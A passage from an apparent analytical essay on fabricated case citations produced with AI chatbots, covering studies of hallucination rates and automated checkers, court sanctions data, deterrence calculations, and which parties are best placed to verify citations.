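Requiring filers to attach a copy of every cited case would make them at least find each one. Federal appeals courts already require a copy of any federal ruling that is not in a publicly accessible database, and some proposals would extend this rule to all cases. In *Mata*, Schwartz would have had nothing to attach to the original brief. Opponents could also check quotations without paying for a database.

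The proposal's main flaw is that a chatbot can make up the copies too, as ChatGPT later did in the same case. A copy is good evidence only if it comes from a source the filer can't control, such as a court's website. A link to that site would be just as useful and much shorter. Long appendices can also hide gaps, as happened in Wilson's filing in Ohio.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

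Checking would matter less if chatbots stopped inventing cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, tested whether they were stopping. The researchers collected real filings that contained fabrications, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of the model behind ChatGPT. The models generated more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free nonprofit database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the citation belonged to a different case.

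The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). These figures underestimate the total error because they leave out real cases that do not support the argument.

Later models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case and may have more trouble finding it.

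GPT-5.1 is now out of date, so its rate is weak evidence about current models. Topaz and colleagues found that in biomedicine, models released in 2026 invented fewer references, though still many. But the Princeton result shows that a newer model can be worse in this respect than an older one, so it is unwise to skip checking just because a model has been upgraded.

### How well software finds the errors

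Liu and colleagues then built a set of 1,300 excerpts to test whether AI could do the checking. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, and only 42 of them were correct.

There were five types of planted error: a nonexistent citation, a case name attached to another case's citation, a wrong page number, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a misstated holding. Each model could search CourtListener and the web, open rulings and search their text. It marked citations as correct, false or undecided in a running record, and had up to 30 steps per excerpt.

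The researchers scored the models on 390 of the excerpts with three measures. Recall is the share of the false passages that the model found. Precision is the share of the passages it flagged that really were false. F1 combines the two, and is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, but its precision was 40.8%, which gives an F1 of 55.0%. Without the search tools, its recall fell to 58.2%. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. It had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%, for an F1 of 68.8%. It raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more errors.

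Suppose a brief has 100 citations and 25 are false, roughly the proportion in the test material. At their test rates, GPT-5 would flag 52 citations (21 false and 31 genuine) and miss four false ones, while Claude Code would flag 21 (16 false and five genuine) and miss nine.

Most real briefs contain a smaller share of errors, which makes the flags less reliable. If only four of the 100 citations are false, and each checker wrongly flags the same share of genuine citations as before, GPT-5 would find three of the four but raise about 39 false alarms, and a busy lawyer might well start ignoring its flags. Claude Code would find two or three of the errors and raise about six false alarms. A lawyer could work through that list, but would still file the brief with at least one false citation unless somebody also checked the citations that weren't flagged.

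Performance also depended on the type of error. GPT-5 found every nonexistent case and every mismatched name, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The nonexistent cases were easier to detect than many that chatbots invent, because the researchers cited series of law reports that do not exist, whereas chatbots often attach a fake case to a real series. The altered quotations were probably harder to spot than many that chatbots invent.

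Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts, which typically had two citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts.

### Paid databases

The poor results on page numbers were largely due to limited access. The official page numbers of many US rulings are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the rulings that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

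Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 65.9%. A self-represented litigant who relies on a free checker could delete genuine citations along with fake ones.

Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all case law. They quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of rulings from all of Canada's courts. The United States is further from free access, so American judges can't assume that everyone who appears before them can check a case as easily.

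### Newer checkers

A test from October 2026 suggests that recent models still struggle to recognise when no suitable authority is available. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took 5,314 passages from US rulings, removed the description of what a cited case had held, and asked models to pick it from a list. For 1,670 passages, the list did not include the right holding, so the correct answer was "none of these".

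Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an older model) of those 1,670 passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list.

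Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person, the number of wrong citations halved. Decision models are cheap enough to make this practical. One matched Gemini's accuracy on the standard version of the task at about 1/55 of the cost.

These figures probably understate what AI can do. Demir mostly used small, inexpensive models, ran the text-generating ones with little or no reasoning, and showed them only the passage that cited the case. A stronger model that also reads the cited ruling should do better. Neither Demir nor the Princeton team tested the strongest models of late 2026 with access to a complete legal database.

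### Relying on the checker

Automated checking could also recreate the original problem, with lawyers trusting the checker instead of the chatbot. Some already treat specialist legal tools this way. The lawyers in *Lacey* had used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tools as well as Google Gemini. Demir cites an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

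UNC Law Library reports that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. A lawyer who saw the link but didn't open it would think the fake case was real. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system to stop such links and label the type of fabrication.

The safest use of these tools is to find sources that don't exist, so that people can spend their time reading the ones that do. That would also help governments and consultancies catch errors like the fictitious references in South Africa's AI policy. If a source exists, a checker can show the passage that supports or contradicts the claim, which is more useful than a verdict alone.

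California's courts may have to decide whether running a checker counts as personal verification. In 2025 a state appeal court wrote that lawyers should have "personally read and verified" every citation. The California Legislature quoted that sentence in its analysis of the bill, but legislators later deleted the word "read" from the citation rule, which could let a lawyer argue that a clean report from a checker is enough. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose advice Carolino quotes, thinks that reasonable verification of AI output may include confirming that a case supports the point it is cited for. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further by requiring lawyers to ensure that no authority is "taken out of context", which is difficult without reading it.

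## Did any response change later behaviour?

Courts, clients and governments hope that remedies will make people check their sources next time. Most of the evidence on whether remedies do this comes from courts, because judges publish their rulings. Specific deterrence means that the lawyers whom judges punished check their citations afterwards, and general deterrence means that other lawyers do.

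### What the case counts show

Charlotin's database held 2,184 rulings in October 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. More than half are from 2026. Vaquill counted the US rulings that involve a lawyer:

| Year | US rulings involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
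| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Many of these rulings did not punish anyone. Charlotin includes warnings, orders to show cause, and a few cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and some were legal fees rather than fines.

Financial penalties may be getting less common. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted all US entries, including those for self-represented litigants. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%), but in 58 of the 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). The gap may narrow because some 2026 rulings only ordered a lawyer to explain, and a fine may follow.

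The penalty in *Mata* was widely publicised in 2023, but it clearly did not make every lawyer check for fabrications, which judges have since found in hundreds of lawyers' filings. The rise in the yearly count is only weak evidence against general deterrence, because the count would probably have risen even if sanctions had deterred many lawyers.

### Why the count is hard to interpret

More lawyers now use AI. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used it in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use grows faster than checking improves, the number of fabrications rises even though each user is more careful.

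More people are also suing without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The average number of such cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Cohen-Sasson does not claim AI caused the rise, but the trend was almost flat before ChatGPT and steepened sharply afterwards.

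Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count. The split was similar a year earlier, with 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers, so lawyers' cases have grown about as fast as everyone else's.

Detection has improved too. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so the low figures for 2023 and 2024 come from searching for older cases. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Robert reports that Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months, which probably brought in more referrals. Judges and opposing lawyers who have read about fake cases are also more likely to look for them.

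The count also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers drafted with AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. For a rough comparison, Cohen-Sasson's data show that plaintiffs with lawyers have filed an average of about 30,600 federal civil cases a quarter since ChatGPT's release. Even if all 361 lawyer rulings from 2026 had come from such cases, that would be fewer than four for every 1,000 new suits. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

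The number of cases has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall is good evidence of whether sanctions work.

Some of the fall may also disappear as older rulings are added to the database. Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390 rulings, about 940 of them from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the entire database at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 rulings from 2025 or earlier must have been added after the year ended. The drop between the first and third quarters of 2026 is only 86 rulings, and late additions on that scale could erase it.

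Rulings also lag behind the filings they address. In the Delaware case where the judge spared local counsel, the fines Law360 reported in November 2026 were for a brief from 2025. A quarterly count of rulings therefore partly reflects how careful lawyers were months earlier.

### Who files fabrications, and who does it again

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the lawyers behind 114 US cases in Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The fabrications came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 rulings named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

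A small practice has fewer people to check a brief and less money for legal databases. Pfefferkorn describes overworked lawyers who see AI as a way to cope with a lack of time. But these figures also don't account for how many briefs firms of each size file. Small firms may simply file a large share of all briefs, and large firms may be better at finding and correcting mistakes before a judge writes about them.

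A sanction can deter only lawyers who hear about it. Pfefferkorn thinks some lawyers never read the news stories about fake citations and then file fake citations themselves. The proposed solution is to require training and make every lawyer declare to every court that they understand AI tools can make mistakes. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file fabrications anyway.

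Self-represented litigants are even harder to reach. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, complaints that showed signs of AI drafting were more likely than others to come from people suing for the first time. Someone who sues once has no colleagues to pass on a warning and little reason to read about other people's sanctions. Judges also tend to be lenient with them. In *Andersen v. Olympus*, a Utah case that Charlotin records, the court warned the plaintiff about misrepresenting the law, and when the plaintiff then cited fabricated cases, it issued another warning.

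Repeat offenders offer the most direct evidence on whether sanctions deter the lawyers who receive them. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases. Four appeared twice, and the fifth, a family lawyer named William Panichi, appeared four times within 30 days. Together they account for about a tenth of the cases.

The low count of five is weak evidence that most lawyers learn from being caught. Most of the rulings came from 2025, so the lawyers had had only months to reoffend. If judges and opponents miss most fabrications, a lawyer who kept filing them after a sanction would usually escape a second one.

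Not every repeat shows that a penalty failed. Panichi's four cases came so close together that he may have filed the later briefs before anybody punished him for the first. Hersh, whom the Fifth Circuit fined in *Fletcher*, is a better example of a penalty failing, because another judge had already sanctioned her. But that first sanction did not include a fine, so her case is weak evidence about whether fines work.

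Some lawyers cite fake cases again within weeks, while already under the judge's scrutiny. The blogger Mike Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. The *Lacey* lawyers did much the same. These lawyers faced an immediate threat of sanctions and still did not read the cases.

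Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A Canadian judge assumed too early that deterrence had worked. In *Ko v. Li*, a lawyer had cited three cases fabricated by ChatGPT. Justice Myers decided in May 2025 not to continue contempt proceedings, partly on the grounds that media coverage had already deterred the lawyer and others. It later emerged that she had not been fully honest with the court, and the proceedings resumed.

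Suspension can prevent repeats without making lawyers more careful. The Ninth Circuit suspended Sethi and Rounds for six months, so they could not file fabrications there during that time. The court also required certified filings from their firm for two years. Those filings are a better test of whether behaviour changed, because anyone can look up the citations.

### Rodriguez's case for a stronger Rule 11

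Rodriguez argues that Rule 11 deters too little. The theory behind the rule is that a rational lawyer weighs the penalty against the benefit of cutting corners. A penalty works if it is certain, severe and quick, and Rodriguez finds current practice weak on all three.

In Rodriguez's survey of federal cases, individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Judges have doubted that such sums are enough. A federal court in Indiana noted in 2025 that penalties on other lawyers had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". It still reduced the recommended fine for a lawyer who had cited fake cases in three briefs from $15,000 to $6,000, and called that sufficient.

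Rodriguez proposes four changes:

- The committee that advises on the rule should define a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers who use AI would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review the argument for logic and merit. They could not delegate this to another person or to software.
- Judges who start sanctions proceedings themselves should apply an objective standard everywhere. Most federal appeals courts already do, but three require conduct resembling contempt, and the one for New York requires bad faith.
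- Lawyers who file AI fabrications should lose the 21-day safe harbour.
- Judges should be able to award legal fees to the opponent even when the opponent has not filed a motion.

The argument for the second change rests on *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three fake cases. His lawyer cited them in a motion, assuming that another attorney had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness at most, which is not bad faith, and imposed no sanction. In most other circuits, the same carelessness could have led to a penalty.

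Rodriguez illustrates the third change with two imaginary lawyers. Hillary discovers that Hal has cited fake cases and prepares a motion for sanctions. If he withdraws the citations within the 21 days, he avoids sanctions and has little reason to work differently on his next brief. Hillary can expose the fakes in her own brief instead, but then she loses her chance to recover her costs under the rule.

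The safe harbour probably matters less in practice than this suggests. Judges started all 46 proceedings Rodriguez lists up to 10 November 2025, and the safe harbour does not apply when a judge acts first. Rodriguez could reply that the 21-day wait discourages opponents from filing motions. But the wait also gives lawyers a strong reason to withdraw a false citation quickly, before a judge relies on it, and abolishing the wait would weaken that reason.

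Awarding fees would make a larger difference. In the Florida case *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, the court ordered a lawyer to pay $85,567.75 in fees and costs, more than 11 times the largest individual fine in Rodriguez's survey. Fee awards would also encourage opponents to look for fakes, making punishment more certain as well as more severe. Some judges already award fees without waiting for an amendment.

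Only four of the 46 proceedings ended without any sanction. Rodriguez's list leaves out cases that ended in a warning, so this count overstates how often judges punish fabrications. Still, a penalty is likely once a judge has opened formal proceedings. A fabrication is more likely to escape punishment before then, because nobody notices it or the judge decides not to pursue it.

### When checking pays

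A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a lawyer has an AI-drafted brief with 20 citations, and checking them all would cost $500 of the lawyer's time. If r is the chance that any one citation is fabricated, the chance that the brief contains at least one fabrication is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^20

Let d be the chance that somebody finds the fabrication and the court punishes it, and L the total loss to the lawyer if that happens. Checking pays for itself when:

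d × P × L > $500

P is about 22% at the lowest fabrication rate from the Princeton tests, 1.23%, and about 74% at the latest, 6.57%. With a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*, checking pays at the lower rate only if the chance of punishment is above about 46%, and at the higher rate only if it is above about 13.5%.

Other losses lower the threshold considerably. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who cited inaccurate and fictitious cases in three filings. A federal judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs in that dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs. The table adds that sum to the fine, then shows two illustrative figures for lost business and lost income.

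| What the lawyer loses if punished | Total | Threshold at a 1.23% fabrication rate | Threshold at a 6.57% fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median sum in Vaquill's count | $3,000 | 76% | 22% |
| A fine like the one in *Mata* | $5,000 | 46% | 13.5% |
| That fine and $10,000 of the opponent's costs | $15,000 | 15% | 4.5% |
| That fine and $20,000 of work from clients who leave | $25,000 | 9% | 2.7% |
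| That fine and $50,000 of income lost during a suspension | $55,000 | 4% | 1.2% |

For a lawyer who thinks only about fines, even these thresholds may be too low. Only 27% of the US lawyer entries in Vaquill's count record any payment. If a lawyer caught by a court has a 27% chance of paying $3,000, the average loss is about $810. At the lower fabrication rate, checking would then cost more than it saves even if courts caught every fabrication. At the higher rate, courts would have to catch about 83% to make checking worthwhile. The true average loss is higher, because $3,000 is a median and doesn't reflect a few very large awards such as the one in *Couvrette*. But small fines alone give lawyers little financial reason to check, so any deterrent effect must come mostly from fees, suspension and embarrassment.

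If software cut the cost of checking from $500 to $50, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its present level. A court would have to use penalties to multiply the lawyer's losses by ten to achieve the same effect.

Better models weaken a lawyer's incentive to check for fabrications. When the fabrication rate falls from 6.57% to 1.23%, the lawyer's potential loss has to be about 3.4 times as large to make checking equally worthwhile. Lawyers may therefore check less as models improve, and a larger share of the remaining fabrications would then reach the court.

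The calculation treats each citation as an independent risk, but fabrications often cluster in the same brief. Clustering makes a clean brief more likely, which raises the thresholds, though a brief with ten fakes is also easier to catch. The $500 allows $25 a citation, which covers little more than finding each case, and reading them all would cost more.

More basically, a fine can deter only a lawyer who knows the risk. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, so he would have put the chance of an invented case close to zero, and no fine would have made checking seem worthwhile to him. News of other lawyers' sanctions can help such people even if they never weigh the fine against the effort of checking, because they learn from it that chatbots invent cases.

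### Consultancies after the refund

Consultancies have no equivalent of Charlotin's database, and most refunds are private, so the evidence comes from a few public incidents. Deloitte's Australian refund could not have influenced its Canadian firm's work on Newfoundland's health plan, which was already finished. News of the plan's false citations came out in November 2025, the month after the refund became public, but the Canadian firm had received its last payment for the plan in March 2025.

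KPMG is a more plausible example of failed general deterrence. It withdrew its report on AI in June 2026, eight months after the Australian refund. If its staff wrote the report after the refund, a rival's public embarrassment did not make them check their claims about UBS and the National Health Service. The withdrawal date does not show when they wrote it, though. The report also had no paying client, so the threat of a refund did not apply.

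Deloitte Australia's corrected report includes a note, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, that describes what Deloitte fixed but not how its staff will check future reports.

A new internal policy would not be strong evidence of change either, because the Australian team had not followed Deloitte's existing one. A run of later reports with accurate references would be convincing.

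The best-documented reforms are the new contract terms that clients in Newfoundland and Australia adopted. These terms make it easier to penalise a supplier who hides AI use. The public evidence is too limited to show whether suppliers now check more carefully.

### Governments after a withdrawal

South Africa has made the most extensive changes. The government's plans include declarations of AI use and an expert panel, in addition to the Home Affairs department's review of its older documents.

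Unlike a replacement file on a website, these measures show that the scandal changed the government's plans. They do not yet show that officials check references. A declaration of AI use depends on the honesty of the person who makes it, and the two suspended officials in the communications department had concealed their use of ChatGPT. An expert panel may notice an invented paper in its own field, but expert reviewers at NeurIPS missed many such papers.

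Cabinet approved South Africa's Home Affairs white paper three weeks before News24 exposed the fake references in the AI policy. The people who compiled the white paper's reference list therefore could not have learned from that scandal, and the later scandal over the white paper does not show that officials ignored the first.

Suspending or dismissing officials, like suspending lawyers, stops them from repeating the mistake while they are away but doesn't show that anyone has learned from it. Some of their colleagues will check more carefully, while others may decide to hide their use of AI better.

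The evidence from Washington and Brussels is weaker still. The White House and ENISA both issued corrected reports, but that doesn't show that staff changed how they prepare new ones. The White House press secretary described the problem as "formatting", which gave staff little reason to change anything except how they format references.

### How to find out

Several of these reforms will produce evidence over the next two years, if anybody collects it.

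| Response | Change in procedure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| *LNU v. Blanche* | The firm's filings must state whether anyone used AI and that the signer reviewed them | The citations in those filings until June 2028 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Bidders must declare how they intend to use AI | References in reports under contracts signed since December 2025 |
| Australia's finance department | Consultancies on its panels must check AI output and keep records | The same suppliers' reports before and after the change |
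| South Africa's Home Affairs department | Lawyers are reviewing documents issued since November 2022 | Error rates in those documents and in later ones |
| South Africa's AI policy | An expert panel and a new draft | The new reference list, before Cabinet approves it |

Researchers studying courts could do much better than counting rulings if they audited filings the way Zhao and colleagues audited scientific papers, but nobody has done this. Zhao and colleagues checked references whether or not anyone had complained about them, so they could calculate a rate of fabrication.

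Such a study would draw a random sample of lawyers' briefs from each month since 2021 and look up every citation. If 1% of briefs contain a fabrication and the researchers want to detect a fall to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 briefs from before the change and 4,700 from after it. This assumes the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm). At 20 citations per brief, that is about 188,000 citations. Software could look them up first, and people would check any it could not find.

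Researchers could separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of better models by comparing courts. If a judge in one district imposes a large, well-publicised penalty, fabrications should fall faster there than in similar districts without one, even though lawyers in all of them use the same AI tools. Because standards for bad faith differ, researchers could also compare New York's federal courts with those where carelessness is enough.

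To test whether sanctions deter the lawyers who receive them, researchers would have to follow individual lawyers. The sample would turn up some who had filed fabrications that nobody noticed. Researchers could compare their later briefs with those of lawyers whom judges had sanctioned for similar errors. If both groups improved equally, the sanctions probably made little difference. Old filings are already public, so the researchers could collect all the later briefs before telling the courts what they had found.

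The same method would work for consultancies and ministries, on a smaller scale. Governments could check the references in the reports they bought from Deloitte and its rivals before and after October 2025. If Deloitte's references improved more than its rivals', that would suggest the refund affected Deloitte in particular. If all the firms improved together, the cause might be general deterrence, new contract terms or better AI, and telling these apart would require a comparison with clients who had not changed their contracts.

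## Who is best placed to check?

The evidence on deterrence is too limited to show which penalty makes people check their sources. Another option is to assign responsibility to whoever could have caught the fabrication most easily.

### Two principles

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the idea of putting a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That person will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the losses they prevent. Suppose a fake case wastes $8,000 of other people's work, and catching it would have cost the drafter $25 or the judge $100. Making the drafter liable prevents the loss for $25 instead of $100.

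Someone who can easily check an AI's output may not know that it needs checking. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to put the loss on whoever is best placed to weigh the precaution against the risk and then act. In *Mata*, Schwartz could easily have looked up his cases, but OpenAI knew far better than he did that ChatGPT invents things.

Under the rival principle, some duties stay with a person regardless of cost. In *Business Guides*, a 1991 case about Rule 11, the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a client who signs a court paper bears a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Court had ruled that the penalty fell on the lawyer who signed and not on the firm. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that penalising firms too would lead them to set up internal checks, according to Casemine's *Individual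 Attorney Liability Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 Affirmed*. His reasoning is close to Calabresi's. Since 1993, Rule 11 has normally made firms share the penalty.

The best argument for a fixed duty is that other people need to rely on it. *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* quotes an English judge's view that courts must be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. Courts could not do this if a lawyer's responsibility for a citation depended on a later argument about who had the most time to check it.

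The two principles conflict less than they seem to. In accident law, a person with a non-delegable duty must compensate the victim but can often recover the money from the contractor who caused the harm. A lawyer could similarly answer to the court for a fake case and then make a claim against whoever supplied it.

| | Cost of checking | Access to the sources | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Lowest, because the drafter knows which passages came from AI | Usually good in firms, often poor for self-represented litigants | Weak if somebody else signs |
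| Signer or supervisor | Low with a few days' notice, high just before a deadline | Usually the same as the drafter's | Strong if fakes are likely to be found |
| Opposing lawyer | Moderate, but applies to honest briefs too | Usually good | Strong in a close case, weak in an easy one |
| Judge, client or minister | High, because they did none of the research | Good for judges, uneven for the others | Strong, but they have little time |
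| Tool maker | Very low for whether a source exists, higher for whether it supports a claim | Nearly complete for a legal database, partial for a general chatbot | Weak while users bear the losses |
| Outsider | Almost nothing for a supposed author, high for most people | Published documents only | A news story, or professional pride |

### Drafters and signers

A Minnesota case shows how little work the drafter's check can take. In *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (Miller, 2025), lawyer Frederic Knaak gave an AI program published cases he had found and expected a brief that cited them. The brief cited cases that do not exist. Knaak could have caught the fake cases in minutes by comparing the brief with his own list, which nobody else had. Judge Miller fined him $1,000, referred him to the professional board and ordered him to give five talks on the dangers of AI.

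The drafter and the signer are often different people. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case in Charlotin's database, a law clerk got the false citations from ChatGPT and the lawyers filed the petition without reviewing it. The court made the lawyers pay the other side's fees, refund their own client and give $1,000 to a legal charity, but the clerk had no licence to lose. Employers can probably influence drafters more effectively than courts can directly.

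Local counsel, the lawyers admitted to a particular court who sign and file papers for colleagues from elsewhere, are a harder case. In the Delaware ruling of November 2026, the local counsel had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, but he avoided the $3,000 sanctions that the other two lawyers received, Law360 reports. The judge found that all three had broken conduct rules, so his limited chance to catch the errors spared him the sanctions but did not remove his duty.

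Other judges have been less forgiving. In *Withers*, the Mississippi fee dispute, the judge fined two local counsel $1,000 each and referred them to the bar, although both had accepted responsibility. In the order, quoted in Spill's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*, the judge warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". In *Versant Funding*, a Florida case, the local counsel paid a $500 fine, half what the drafter paid, and shared liability for the opponent's fees.

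The Delaware approach is fair to the individual, but it gives lead counsel a reason to send drafts late, because a late draft can excuse the local counsel who signs it. Local counsel can avoid filing fake citations by refusing to sign until they have read the cases. But that may mean missing a deadline, which hurts the client, so sending the draft early is the less harmful precaution.

Extra signatures don't guarantee extra checking, because each signer may assume another has read the cases. The highest local court in Washington, D.C. held that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility", though ComplexDiscovery reports that one judge urged a narrower reading. A Kansas federal judge fined the lawyer who took responsibility for a brief $5,000 and two lawyers at another firm $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*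 (2026). One of those two also had to file a certificate describing the firm's procedures, the kind of internal check Marshall had in mind. Delaware's Chancery Court fined a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger $2,500 but decided not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

### Opposing lawyers

In September 2025 a California appeal court made it costly to miss an opponent's fabrications. Amir Mostafavi, the appellant's lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. He then ran the opening brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law library blog, reports that 21 of the brief's 23 quotations from cases were still fabricated.

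The judges fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. They found the appeal frivolous but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) calls the ruling possibly the first to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's AI fabrications.

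*Noland* withheld a benefit without creating a duty to check. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says that lawyers have no general obligation to police an opponent's filings, but that recent rulings are moving toward one. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) presents detection as "financial self-defense". But the money at stake normally belongs to the client, who would have to sue the lawyer to recover it.

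Judge Miller also criticised the opposing lawyer in *Nuvola*, John Braun, who told her that he had not looked up Knaak's cases because he thought he had the winning argument. He was right, and she denied Knaak's motion because the arbitration agreement did not cover the dispute. But she found his failure to check troubling and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". She did not sanction him, because he had cited no fake cases himself.

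Braun's choice probably saved his client money, but it shows a weakness in relying on opponents to check. Opponents do this to win, so they have the least reason to check when the other side's argument is already failing, even though the judge still has to deal with the fake cases.

Criticism of such lawyers has grown since then. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote in *Dec v. Mullin* that an opponent's failure to catch false citations "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports a harsher result in another California case, about custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer, who represented a man named Torres, copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. When Torres appealed, the court agreed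 that the judge had been wrong to rely on the fakes but held that Torres had lost the right to complain about them.

That outcome is easier to defend than a general duty to check opponents' briefs, because Torres's lawyer had put the false citations into a document of her own. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. April Dawson, a law school dean, replies that lawyers should read the cases their opponents rely on and would then notice any that don't exist. Her argument covers the main cases in a brief but is weaker for minor citations, which lawyers have traditionally looked up only when something seemed wrong.

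Opponents who do check can be very effective. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the defendants identified fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner spotted errors in an emergency motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies and training, and it later found errors in its earlier filings too.

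Courts sometimes award fees to a party for checking its opponent's citations. Barago cites an Oregon appeal in which the offending side owed just over $8,000 for its opponent's time. In a California federal case, the judge awarded fees and also barred the defendant from replacing the fake citations with new ones. A New York judge, however, refused fees to a defendant who complained only after others had found the fakes.

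Fee awards cover time spent on a brief that contains fabrications, but no court pays for checking a brief that contains none. Payment may also be slow. Law360 reports that the New York lawyer who owed nearly $39,000 had given the lawyers who exposed him the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

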